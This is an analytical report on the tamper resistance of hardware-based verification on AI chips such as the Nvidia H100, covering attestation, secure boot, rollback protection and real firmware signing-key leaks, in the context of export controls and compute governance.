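# Tamper resistance of hardware-based verification mechanisms on AI chips

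## Verifying AI compute on hardware the owner controls

AI chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. A verification mechanism is a feature of such a chip that gives an outside party evidence about the chip's location, settings, use or firmware (the low-level code it loads when it starts). Governments want this evidence mainly to enforce export controls. Researchers also propose using it to check compliance with international agreements on AI. Both uses are difficult because the chip sits in a building that belongs to the party being checked.

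Suppose a regulator has allowed ten thousand chips to go to an overseas data centre. The regulator's server sends chip number 4,117 a random number, so that the owner cannot answer with a recording of an old reply. The reply contains the random number, the chip's identity, its firmware version and a digital signature that only chip 4,117 should be able to produce. If the signature is valid, it is good evidence that somebody used the private key that the manufacturer put into that chip. The regulator also needs to know that the key exists only inside the chip, that the chip really runs the firmware it reports, and that nobody has interfered with the circuits that took the measurements.

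The United States may soon have to make such decisions routinely. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act would have the Commerce Department require a mechanism for tracking the location or monitoring the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly. It may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" also count. That version gives the department up to a year and limits it to techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. If the final text keeps the feasibility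 limit, the first mechanisms will have to work on chips similar to today's.

### Location, permission and workload

A location claim is a claim that a chip is where its export licence allows it to be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which servers at known places send the chip challenges and estimate its distance from the delay of its signed replies. The scheme fails if the owner can copy the chip's private key into a second device, leave that device in the approved building and ship the chip elsewhere. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had argued alongside others in an industry group that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. According to Eastland, it has now announced that "neocloud" customers outside the US (firms that rent out AI computing) must adopt its Fleet Intelligence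 software, which can track processors for US government audits. Such software can give good evidence about honest customers, but it needs hardware protection to stop dishonest ones from tampering with it.

Licences go further than tracking because they let an outside party stop a chip as well as observe it. An offline licence is a signed file that allows one chip a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used up this allowance, it shuts down or slows until the owner obtains another licence. Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed chips, planned a bill that would cover tracking and also prevent unlicensed chips from starting. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, under which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. Defeating an AI licence would matter more than cheating Intel, because it would provide computing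 power that a government has tried to withhold rather than some extra processor features. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that firmware-based switches, the quickest to deploy, could be defeated by a sophisticated physical attack on a single point of failure. It proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, every one of which checks for authorisation.

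O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim about a chip's workload: how much computation the chip has carried out, whether the work was AI training or something else, and details such as whether a developer kept a certain dataset out of training or ran a certain safety test. The first is the simplest, and it would support rules such as US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which required developers to report any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Because a developer can leave chips out of its report, the verifier also needs evidence of which chips were connected to one another, even if the count from every reported chip is accurate. For the detailed claims, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggests using the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor.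 As long as the isolation holds, a verifier can trust the TEE's output without seeing the model or the data.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

These claims all depend on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash can therefore identify a file, but it does not show who made the file, because an owner who alters it can hash the new version as easily as the manufacturer hashed the original.

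A message authentication code relies on a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. The sender feeds the message and the key into a function and attaches the result to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the results match. An outsider without the key cannot produce a valid code, but the receiver can, so the code does not prove to a third party who wrote the message. Every device that can check these codes also contains the key, so an owner who extracts it could forge them.

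Public-key cryptography avoids this by using a pair of keys. The holder of the private key digitally signs the hash of a file, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. If the keys are long enough, no known method can work out the private key from the public one on existing computers.

A toy version shows the check at work. Let a firmware file consist of three numbers, 13, 6 and 19, where the 6 is the largest number of other chips with which this chip will exchange data. Let the hash be the sum mod 33, meaning the remainder of the sum on division by 33. The sum is 38, so the hash is 5. The manufacturer signs with RSA, a widely used signature scheme, in which the private key is here the exponent 7 and the public key the pair (3, 33):

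- The manufacturer computes the signature, 5^7 mod 33 = 14, and sends it out with the file.
- The chip, which stores only the public key, computes 14^3 mod 33 = 5. It hashes the file, gets 5 again, and runs it.
- The owner raises the limit from 6 to 9 and leaves the signature alone. The sum is now 41 and the hash 8. The signature still yields 5, the two numbers differ, and the chip rejects the file.

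To get the altered file accepted, the owner would need the signature for 8, which is 8^7 mod 33 = 2. With numbers this small, anyone could find it by trial and error, or could lower the 13 to 10 to keep the sum at 38. Real schemes prevent both attacks by using a proper hash function and, in place of 33, a number at least 2,048 bits long. The owner would instead have to steal the private key, replace the public key stored in the chip, disturb the chip at the moment of comparison, or load an older file that has a genuine signature and a known flaw.

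The regulator in the opening case also has to know which public key belongs to chip 4,117. It learns this from a certificate, a short file, signed by the manufacturer, that pairs the chip's identity with its public key. The manufacturer's signing key may have its own certificate, signed with a higher key, and so on up to a root key whose public half the regulator obtained in advance. With this certificate chain, the regulator can check ten thousand device keys while storing a single root key. However, anyone who obtains a private key high in the chain can issue certificates for chips that do not exist.

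### The owner as attacker

Data centre operators already use these tools to keep out hackers, thieves and malicious customers. The building provides part of the protection, because the computers sit behind physical barriers, sensors and alarms (Anderson 2020, "Tamper Resistance", in *Security Engineering*). *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) states that current TEEs are not secure against physical attack, and that anyone who relies on them trusts the people with physical access not to try. In compute verification, the operator is the potential attacker and also controls the barriers and alarms. CNAS similarly concludes that manufacturers do not typically design products on the market to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the hardware.

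An owner who has physical possession of a chip can study it in private and take time doing so. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip has a working life of about three years. They suggest that frequent replacement helps the defender, because designers can fix the flaws of one generation in the next, and attackers then have to start over. This helps only to the extent that old chips lose their value. An owner who can't get new chips has a strong reason to keep using and studying the old ones.

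The owner can also destroy some chips to study them. Anderson describes the locked iPhone 5c from the San Bernardino shooting, whose processor held an encryption key in fuses that are visible under an electron microscope. Investigators might have been able to read the fuses, but doing so would have destroyed the processor, and they had only one phone. A data-centre owner with ten thousand identical chips can dissolve, grind down and photograph a few dozen of them to learn the design, then use a gentler method on the rest. The equipment is also affordable, since a focused ion beam workstation, which cuts and rewires circuits at nanometre scale, rents for about a hundred dollars an hour. In 1991, IBM engineers sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. Anderson considers the scheme dated, partly because the outsiders now rent the organisations'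 tools. A government or a large AI developer would still belong among the funded organisations.

Makers of printers and games consoles have long sold products to customers who want to defeat the protection inside them. Satellite television companies had the same problem with pirates. Better access cards helped, but Anderson credits much of the improvement to legal action. A regulator may be able to take legal action against a company within its jurisdiction, but not against a foreign state, which is where O'Gara and colleagues expect hardware mechanisms to be most valuable.

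How well this experience carries over to AI chips is uncertain. Much of the research on physical protection concerns smart cards and small controllers that use little power. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so any protective enclosure must also let out a lot of heat. But an AI chip also has smaller features and more layers of wiring, which can make a particular circuit harder to find and reach.

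### Degrees of protection and degrees of hostility

Writers on the subject use "tamper-proof" and "tamper-resistant" loosely. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if it makes tampering impossible for every relevant attacker, given their capabilities and budget, and tamper-resistant if it puts tampering beyond the budget of some relevant attackers but not all. Both terms therefore depend on which attackers are considered relevant. A chip may be tamper-proof if those attackers are all companies, but only tamper-resistant if they include a state.

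Tamper-evident measures let an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but do not prevent it. Tamper-responding measures (O'Gara and colleagues write "tamper-respondent") act when the device detects tampering, for instance by deleting its keys when someone opens the enclosure. The effect depends on which key is deleted. If a chip loses only its identity key, it can no longer send believable reports but may still compute, whereas losing a key it needs to start up makes it useless to the owner.

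The owner's behavior determines which of these a verifier needs. O'Gara and colleagues adopt three settings from Aarne, Fist and Withers. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little on attacks and are very averse to discovery, as a cloud company with a large legitimate business usually would be. In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid getting caught, like a state that breaks a treaty while claiming to comply. In an openly adversarial setting, attackers spend very large sums and do not care about being discovered, like a state that has renounced the treaty and kept the chips.

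Tamper evidence is useful only if the owner fears discovery and someone inspects the hardware. CNAS considers it potentially sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible, and proposes starting with tamper evidence and working towards tamper-proofing, which would make inspections less necessary. It estimates that adequate hardware security would take leading firms between 18 months and four years of technical effort. If the owner is openly hostile, a broken seal only shows that the protection was defeated, so the mechanism must either withstand tampering or disable the chip.

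### One chip at a time, or every chip at once

A verifier needs to know more than how strong a single chip is. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2017) defines a class break as a vulnerability that breaks an entire class of systems, not just one. A burglar needs skill and time to pick a mechanical lock, and has to start again at the next door. But an electronic hotel lock may have a design flaw that lets an attacker make a card for every door, and if the attacker publishes the software, people without any skill can do the same.

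Smart cards are a closer comparison. Two cards with the same physical protection can differ greatly in how much an attacker gains by breaking one. According to Anderson, pay-TV cards often held a secret key common to all subscribers, so a pirate who broke one card could sell hundreds of thousands of copies. Someone who breaks a bank card can loot only one account.

The total cost of defeating a mechanism across a fleet of AI chips is *F* + *nc*, where *F* is the cost of developing the attack, *c* is the cost of carrying it out on one more chip, and *n* is the number of chips the cheater needs. In a class break, *c* is close to zero, so *F* is nearly the whole cost, however large the fleet. In an attack by hand, *nc* dominates as *n* grows. O'Gara and colleagues put the clusters used for frontier training at more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If defeating a mechanism took one technician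 one working day per chip, 100,000 chips would take that technician 400 years of 250 working days. A state could hire 400 technicians and finish in a year, so the need for manual work does not guarantee safety, but such an operation is expensive, ruins some of the chips and is hard to hide.

Laboratory work on a few sacrificed chips can lead to a class break if it yields a signing key or firmware flaw that works on all the others. The months spent on that work then count towards *F*. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design between chips so that one successful attack works on only a fraction of them.

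The number of chips an owner must compromise depends on the form of cheating. To hide the location of a thousand smuggled chips by copying their keys, the owner must extract a thousand keys if each chip has its own. A limit on how many chips may be linked together is easier to evade. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a small number of compromised devices could act as a bridge, carrying training results between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Attacking so few devices by hand may be cheap enough to be practical.

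## How an AI chip checks its firmware and reports its state

The value of chip 4,117's reply to the regulator depends on what happened when the chip started up. In secure boot, a chip runs a piece of firmware only if its digital signature is valid, but this gives an outsider no evidence that unapproved firmware was kept off the chip. The chip provides that evidence through attestation, in which it sends out a signed report of its identity and of the firmware and settings it is running. Attestation does not stop any firmware from running.

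The main public example is Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that data centres use for AI. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes public documentation on AI chip security as quite limited. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) filled some of the gaps in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100 and comparing it with Nvidia's patents.

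### From power-on to running firmware

A chain of checks has to begin with a component that nothing else checks. Engineers call this component the root of trust, because every later check depends on it working correctly. It can be a separate security chip on the same circuit board, or a boot ROM, which is a small program that the manufacturer builds permanently into the AI chip. Nobody can alter a boot ROM afterwards, even to fix a flaw.

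The H100 can have both. In a 2024 thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, an Nvidia engineer gave the order in which the parts start. Combined with the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, it goes as follows:

1. The CEC, a security chip made by Microchip that sits beside the GPU on boards that have one, checks the firmware in the board's flash memory. The GPU may boot from that memory only if the check succeeds.
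2. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small controller inside the GPU, starts from its own boot ROM and checks the signature on its firmware a second time.
3. The driver, which is the software on the host computer that operates the GPU, places two more firmware files in the host's memory. It sends the FSP the address of the smaller file with its hashes, public keys and signatures. The FSP copies the file and verifies the signature.
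4. The smaller file now runs. It copies the larger file into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it on the GPU System Processor (GSP), the controller that manages the GPU's resources.
5. The GSP starts SEC2, a controller for confidential computing, meaning the features that isolate a customer's workload from the machine's operator and attest that the isolation is on.

The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the exchange in steps 3 and 4 the same way. Copying the file is important because the host's memory belongs to the owner, who could otherwise swap the file after the check. The hardware then prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset, according to Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023).

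The double check in steps 1 and 2 helps against an owner who replaces the CEC with a chip that approves everything, because the FSP's boot ROM would still reject altered firmware. It would not help if the owner had Nvidia's signing key. A signature check can also be unsafe even if its code is correct. Petrie and Aarne (2025) caution in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that secure boot is not completely resistant to physical attack, since an attacker may disturb the chip's voltage at the moment of the check.

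### Old firmware with a valid signature

The signature on old firmware normally stays valid even after the manufacturer finds a flaw in that firmware. Rollback protection addresses this with a counter that can only increase. If the counter is at *m*, the chip runs firmware version *v* only if its signature is valid and *v* is at least *m*.

Suppose that version 11 of a chip's firmware has no licence check, version 12 adds one, and version 13 fixes a flaw that let owners bypass it. The manufacturer has signed all three. If the counter is at 11, an owner can escape the licence check by reinstalling version 11. Raising the counter to 12 prevents that, but the owner can still install version 12 and use the flaw. Raising it to 13 prevents both. Petrie points out that one flawed release remains exploitable indefinitely on every chip whose counter has not moved past it.

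The manufacturer can set the counter in the factory for new chips. For chips already in a data centre, the owner has to install the update, and an owner who plans to cheat has a reason not to update some of them. Petrie therefore suggests that regulators ask for an attestation of the counter's value, which the manufacturer could add to the report if it is missing. The counter also needs memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Fuses inside the chip are suitable because the chip can blow them but not restore them, but space is scarce because each fuse can be used only once. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits for a second counter of used licences.

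The evidence that the H100 has rollback protection comes from a product brief that Petrie quotes, which says that the CEC implements "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation" (key revocation makes a device reject a signing key that it used to accept). Petrie infers that the H100 already has the most important security features that offline licences need. This inference is reasonable, but the brief describes one model, the H100 NVL, and the Nvidia engineer lists the CEC only "if present". The brief also says that the CEC checks the firmware stored on the board, whereas the GSP's firmware arrives with the driver. Nertney includes software rollback among the attacks that the H100 should withstand, but doesn't explain which counter covers the firmware from the driver. A regulator would need to know this, because an update that added a licence check might well put the check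 in that firmware.

### Measuring the firmware and signing the report

Measuring a piece of firmware means computing its hash and storing the result where later firmware cannot change it. The chip signs a report of these measurements using keys that trace back to one installed at manufacture. Nertney explains that Nvidia burns a unique private key, the device key, into the fuses of every H100, keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key. At each full reset, the chip derives a second key pair, the attestation key, by combining a fused secret with measurements of its firmware. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the report.

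The chip derives the same attestation key each time it runs the same firmware, so a reset does not replace a stolen key. New firmware gives the chip a new key, but the old key's certificate still has a valid signature, so the verifier also needs a way to stop accepting it. A thief who obtains the device key can certify any number of new attestation keys in that chip's name.

Gu and colleagues found five certificates in the H100's chain. The GPU supplies two, for the attestation key and the device key, and the driver supplies the other three, for Nvidia's root key, the GPU model and the authority that certified the device. Since the owner could tamper with the driver, the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. The attestation report contains a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions, and 64 measurement records, each with the hash of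 one component.

### The verifier's checks

Nertney describes the procedure of Nvidia's remote attestation service in 30 steps. The steps that determine whether a verifier should accept a report concern four things.

The random number that guards against replayed reports is at least 128 bits long. Nvidia's service also stores each number for 24 hours and rejects a second request that uses it for the same chip.

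**Certificates.** The verifier checks every signature from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root, and then the signature on the report. It also queries an online service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. If a certificate is only on hold, the verifier's output includes a warning, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*. A regulator would have to decide in advance whether to treat that warning as a failure.

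**Reference values.** To check the hashes, the verifier needs their expected values, which Nvidia publishes in signed files. The IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api* shows separate entries for individual driver and firmware releases. The verifier reads the version numbers in the report, fetches the matching files and compares the hashes with the expected values. Nertney's procedure also lets the verifier's operator accept known mismatches.

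Nvidia can withdraw a firmware version by revoking its file of reference values, after which the verification service rejects reports that depend on that file. This adds to the protection from the chip's own counter. A chip with its counter at 12 can still boot a flawed version 12, but the service can reject its report. Revocation is weaker protection for offline licences, where the chip has to stop itself without contacting a server. It also fails if the flaw is in the code that measures later firmware, because an attacker could then make that code record false hashes.

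A regulator can run these checks without Nvidia's service. Nertney mentions local verification for isolated sites, though their revocation data may be out of date. Intel (2026) offers a verifier for the H100 and its successor, the B200. But the certificates still lead to Nvidia's root key, and the reference values come from Nvidia. Nvidia (2026) does not support certificates from anyone else for its external roots of trust. Another government could therefore check the signatures on its own computers but would still depend on an American company's keys.

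### What an accepted report proves

An accepted report shows that somebody used a key certified for a genuine H100 to sign these measurements after the verifier sent the challenge. It does not show that the key exists only inside the chip or that the hardware is unmodified.

Some hardware changes do show up in the measurements. Nvidia has a repair procedure that permanently switches off faulty memory channels by programming fuses. Nvidia issued an advisory when this repair altered the measurements and caused GPUs to fail attestation with drivers that did not recognise the change. The measurements changed because the fuses hold settings that the chip can read and hash. If an owner soldered a wire to the power supply, the firmware and settings would not change, so the hashes would stay the same.

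The report also leaves out software that a regulator might expect it to cover. In a second forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that the check against the reference values still passed after they loaded a modified driver module. According to the reply, the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. Nvidia's attestation does not check the part of the driver that runs in the host's operating system. If a regulator's location or reporting software ran on the host, the GPU's report would not show whether the owner had changed it.

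Evidence about the host has to come from the central processor (CPU). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a check in which the verifier examines both the GPU's report and an Intel CPU's report on the software loaded at start-up. The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two processors, and researchers have forged CPU reports through physical attacks.

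These limits exist because the design was meant to let companies rent GPUs in a shared cloud without exposing their data to the cloud provider. Nertney's goals for the H100 are to stop the host from reading or altering a customer's code and data, and to withstand "basic physical attacks", such as using a device to record traffic between the CPU and GPU. The paper puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Gu and colleagues also exclude attackers who open the chip's package to probe it, arguing that this is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A cloud provider would rarely ruin an expensive GPU to read one customer's data, but an owner with thousands of chips could accept losing some.

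Nertney also excludes denial of service, because a host can always cut off the GPU's power or network. The host also controls whether confidential computing is on, by sending the GPU a command and resetting it. Cloud customers can respond by taking their work elsewhere, but a regulator can't, so it needs a rule that treats a missing report as a violation. That rule requires a complete list of the chips that should be reporting.

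A regulator could in principle measure how much computation an H100 has done by using its performance counters, which track arithmetic operations and data traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, citing work by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, notes that these counters exist for debugging and were not designed to resist tampering. Nertney adds that Nvidia disables them when confidential computing is fully on, since they could reveal what a customer is doing. A regulator therefore cannot use the H100's existing counters while the chip's strongest isolation is on.

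### Blackwell and later hardware

Blackwell, the generation after the H100, encrypts NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's main memory, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* says only that data in the memory is "protected", so the claim needs confirmation from Nvidia. The H100 leaves this memory unencrypted. Nertney justifies this on the grounds that the memory sits inside the GPU's package, beyond the reach of common attack tools. Encrypting NVLink or the memory would make data harder to steal, but it would not protect the device key in the fuses.

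The start-up sequence may also have changed. Gu and colleagues infer from Nvidia's driver code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, whereas the FSP starts it on the H100. They interpret this as a gradual move of security functions into SEC2.

Nvidia has also extended attestation beyond GPUs. Its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers network adapters such as the ConnectX-9 and the switch chip for the sixth generation of NVLink. On the BlueField-3, a network processor, Nvidia puts hashes of the hardware configuration and firmware into the certificates themselves. Reports from switches and adapters could help a regulator establish which chips were connected to one another, which a GPU's own report may not show. Attesting more devices also gives an attacker more places to look for keys. In the switch system for the Blackwell-based GB200, Nvidia stores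 the identity keys in an external root of trust, an internal one or a standard security chip called a TPM, depending on the component.

### What Nvidia has not published

It is uncertain which part of the chip signs the attestation report. Gu and colleagues conclude from Nvidia's patents that only SEC2 can access the device key and that SEC2 generates the report, but the Nvidia engineer in the forum thread says that a section of the GSP signs it. Gu and colleagues consider a similar discrepancy between the FSP and SEC2 unimportant, because both controllers lie inside the trusted part of the chip. That is correct if the attacker is outside the chip, but if the attacker can open it, an evaluator has to know which circuits handle the key to judge how well they resist probing.

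The same team scanned the H100's control registers, the addresses through which the host reads and changes the GPU's settings. With confidential computing on, 99.78 per cent of the 4.2 million reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia has not published what those locations do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain why they remain open. The GPU's firmware is also closed-source, so a regulator can confirm that a chip runs the version Nvidia signed but cannot examine what that version does.

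### The secrets and checks in the chain

The table below uses the H100 as an example. "One chip" means that each successful attack affects only one chip. Such an attack still becomes a class break if the attacker finds a cheap way to repeat it.

| Secret or check | Where it sits | Who controls it | What its failure permits | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Inside the GPU | Nvidia, until manufacture; nobody afterwards | Unsigned firmware from the earliest stage, with no repair by update | All chips of the design |
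| External root of trust (CEC) | Separate chip on some boards | Nvidia and the CEC's maker; the owner has physical access | Loss of the outer firmware check and possibly of rollback protection | One if the owner replaces it; all boards that use it if its design is flawed |
| Firmware signing key | Nvidia's own systems | Nvidia | Altered firmware that passes secure boot | All chips that accept the key |
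| Signature check | CEC and controllers inside the GPU | Nvidia writes the code; the owner controls power and surroundings | Unsigned firmware | One if the owner disturbs the check physically; all if the code is flawed |
| Rollback counter | CEC, where present; any counter inside the GPU is undocumented | Nvidia sets it at the factory; the owner installs later updates | Old signed firmware with known flaws | One if the owner skips an update; all if Nvidia does not raise the minimum |
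| Device key | Fuses inside the GPU | The chip alone, if Nvidia destroyed every copy | Reports in the chip's name from any machine, with any contents | One chip |
| Attestation key | Derived inside the GPU at each reset | The chip alone | False reports in the chip's name until the verifier rejects the key | One chip |
| Certificate authority keys | Nvidia's own systems | Nvidia | Valid certificates for chips that do not exist | All, since the verifier can no longer tell real chips from invented ones |
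| Random challenge | Verifier's server | Regulator or its chosen verifier | Replay of old reports | One per recording; all if the numbers are predictable |
| Reference values and the key that signs them | Nvidia's online service | Nvidia | Acceptance of altered firmware as genuine | All chips that report the affected version |
| Revocation data | Nvidia's online service and local copies | Nvidia; whoever maintains the copies | Continued acceptance of stolen keys and withdrawn firmware | Every chip whose key or firmware Nvidia has revoked |
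| CPU attestation | CPU in the host computer | Intel or AMD; the owner has physical access | An altered driver that the GPU's report does not reveal | GPUs in one server, or many servers if the attacker can reuse a stolen CPU key |

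## Leaked signing keys and firmware that cannot be withdrawn

A valid signature on a firmware file proves that someone signed the file with the manufacturer's key, but not that the manufacturer approved it. In the earlier toy example, an owner who has stolen the private exponent can compute the altered file's signature, which is 2. The chip computes 2^3 mod 33 = 8, hashes the file, gets 8 again, and runs it. The manufacturer would have produced the same signature for that file, so a better signature check could not distinguish the forgery from an approved release.

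A leaked signing key therefore leads to a class break, and if the thief publishes the key, other chip owners can use it without stealing it themselves.

Attestation can still detect forged firmware signed with a leaked key, because the firmware's hash matches no reference value. This works only if the thief cannot also forge the reference values and the forged firmware loads too late to falsify the measurements. Offline licences lack this check, so a leaked firmware key threatens them more directly than it threatens attestation reports.

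### How signing keys get out

Manufacturers lose control of signing keys in several ways. Outsiders steal them, employees publish them by accident, products ship with test keys that many companies hold, and insiders may misuse keys that they have permission to use. (Attackers can also calculate a key from faulty signatures or read one out of a single chip, but those are failures of the mathematics and the hardware.)

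The best-known theft of firmware keys hit MSI, a Taiwanese maker of PCs and motherboards. Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* dates the attack to March 2023. The ransomware group Money Message claimed responsibility and demanded $4 million, according to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. The group later said that MSI had decided not to pay, and began publishing the data. The firmware security company Binarly examined the data, and its *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) lists firmware signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 166 products, although early press reports said 116.

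Boot Guard is Intel's secure boot for the first code a PC runs. A small Intel program checks the PC maker's public key against a hash in the chipset's fuses. It uses that key to verify a second key, then uses the second key to verify the first block of the PC maker's firmware. With the leaked private keys, an attacker can sign an altered first block and Boot Guard will accept it. Binarly compared MSI's published firmware with earlier releases and found no sign that the intruders had planted malicious code.

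In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ stole and leaked signing keys from Nvidia. The keys belonged to two certificates for Windows drivers and programs, which had expired in 2014 and 2018. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reports that the first malware signed with them appeared one day after the leak. Criminals could use the keys to pass off malicious drivers as Nvidia's, and Windows accepted the drivers even though the certificates had expired. The accounts of the theft do not mention the keys that sign Nvidia's GPU firmware, whose leak would have mattered far more for compute verification.

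Clevo, which builds laptops that other brands sell, included the private keys for its version of Boot Guard in a public firmware update package. CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) states that Clevo had reportedly removed the package by October 2025 but had not announced a repair. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), who both work for Binarly, date the first report of the leak to March 2025 in their talk *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*. An earlier version of the talk lists eleven affected firmware releases, eight of them for Gigabyte laptops.

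PKfail involved both an accidental leak and the reuse of a test key. Most PCs start with firmware that follows the UEFI standard, and UEFI's form of secure boot depends on a master key called the Platform Key. American Megatrends (AMI), which writes firmware for many PC makers, supplied a test Platform Key with its sample code. The PC makers should have replaced it with their own keys, and its certificate contained the words "DO NOT TRUST", but many shipped it anyway. In January 2023, somebody published source code on GitHub that included the private half of one such key, in a file with a four-character password. The code stayed there until June.

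Binarly's *PKfail Untrusted Platform Keys Undermine Secure Boot on UEFI Ecosystem*, published in July 2024, counts almost 900 affected devices and 22 test keys in firmware released between May 2012 and June 2024. Anyone who has the private half of a device's Platform Key can rewrite the device's lists of permitted and forbidden software, then start any code with Secure Boot still on. The immediate danger is smaller than the total of 900 suggests, because Binarly found the private half of only one key in public, which Matrosov and Pagani trace to 364 products. For the other devices, an attacker would have to obtain the key from AMI or one of the many companies that received its sample code.

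AMI told the CERT Coordination Center that it provides test keys for development, not production. The center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that no automatic safeguard stops such a key from reaching a finished product. A device checks new software against the keys it already holds, and the warning in the certificate's name does not affect that check.

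*PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports that users had uploaded 10,095 firmware images to a free service, and that 791 of them contained an untrusted key (7.8 per cent, though the article gives 8.5). These images came from medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. Publicity seems to have helped, because by October 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found almost no newly affected firmware that year. Supermicro was slower to respond to a similar warning about a test key in the firmware of its server management controllers. The key had not leaked, but Supermicro was still using it to sign part of the firmware when Matrosov and Pagani gave their earlier talk.

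An insider could get unauthorized firmware signed without leaking the key. Petrie warns that an employee of the chip manufacturer could introduce a backdoor or create a modified firmware version. The manufacturer might see nothing unusual except one more signature in its records.

Binarly sells tools that detect such problems, so it has a reason to stress them, but Supermicro and Fujitsu both acknowledged that PKfail affected their products. It is harder to judge how far the record applies to AI chips. PC firmware passes through many companies, each of which may hold keys, while Nvidia signs the firmware for its own GPUs, which leaves fewer chances for a careless leak. However, outsiders reached signing keys inside Nvidia's network in the Lapsus$ theft, and a state would have more reason to steal a GPU firmware key than a criminal gang had to steal MSI's.

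### Harmful releases with a genuine signature

A manufacturer can cause the same damage without leaking a key if it signs and releases a file that switches off a restriction. Owners can use that file just as they would a forged one.

In February 2021, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a graphics card for games, with a limiter that halved the card's speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to make the card less attractive to miners, who were buying up the supply. It told journalists that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented users from removing the limiter, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*.

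In March, Nvidia released driver 470.05 to developers and Windows testers without part of the RTX 3060's mining limiter, and reviewers soon found that the card could mine at full speed (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The card's signature checks did not block the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. Notebookcheck reported that the mining rate rose from 25 million hashes per second to between 45 and 50 million. Nvidia blamed internal development code included by mistake and removed the driver from its site. But the driver had no expiry date, and people with copies could share them. A card without the limiter could earn about $5 a day, so miners had an incentive to keep using the driver.

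The limiter failed only partly. The driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and it still checked the width of the card's connection to the rest of the computer, which is often narrow in mining rigs. Such additional checks are useful because a single mistaken release may not remove all of them.

Nvidia's repair protected only new cards. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, reports that cards shipped from mid-May required driver 466.27 or later. Smith guesses that Nvidia blew one or more fuses in these chips to make them reject older card firmware, and that the newer firmware then rejected older drivers. Cards already in use could keep running the March driver. Nvidia sold both kinds of card under the same name, so buyers could not tell them apart from the label. A regulator in a similar position would need the manufacturer's records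 to know which chips still accepted the faulty release.

Nvidia develops several series of drivers in parallel, so a higher version number does not always mean a newer driver. Driver 466.27, for example, is newer than driver 470.05. A rollback counter that compared these numbers would have allowed the faulty 470.05 and blocked the repaired 466.27. Rollback protection therefore needs a separate security number that increases with each fix.

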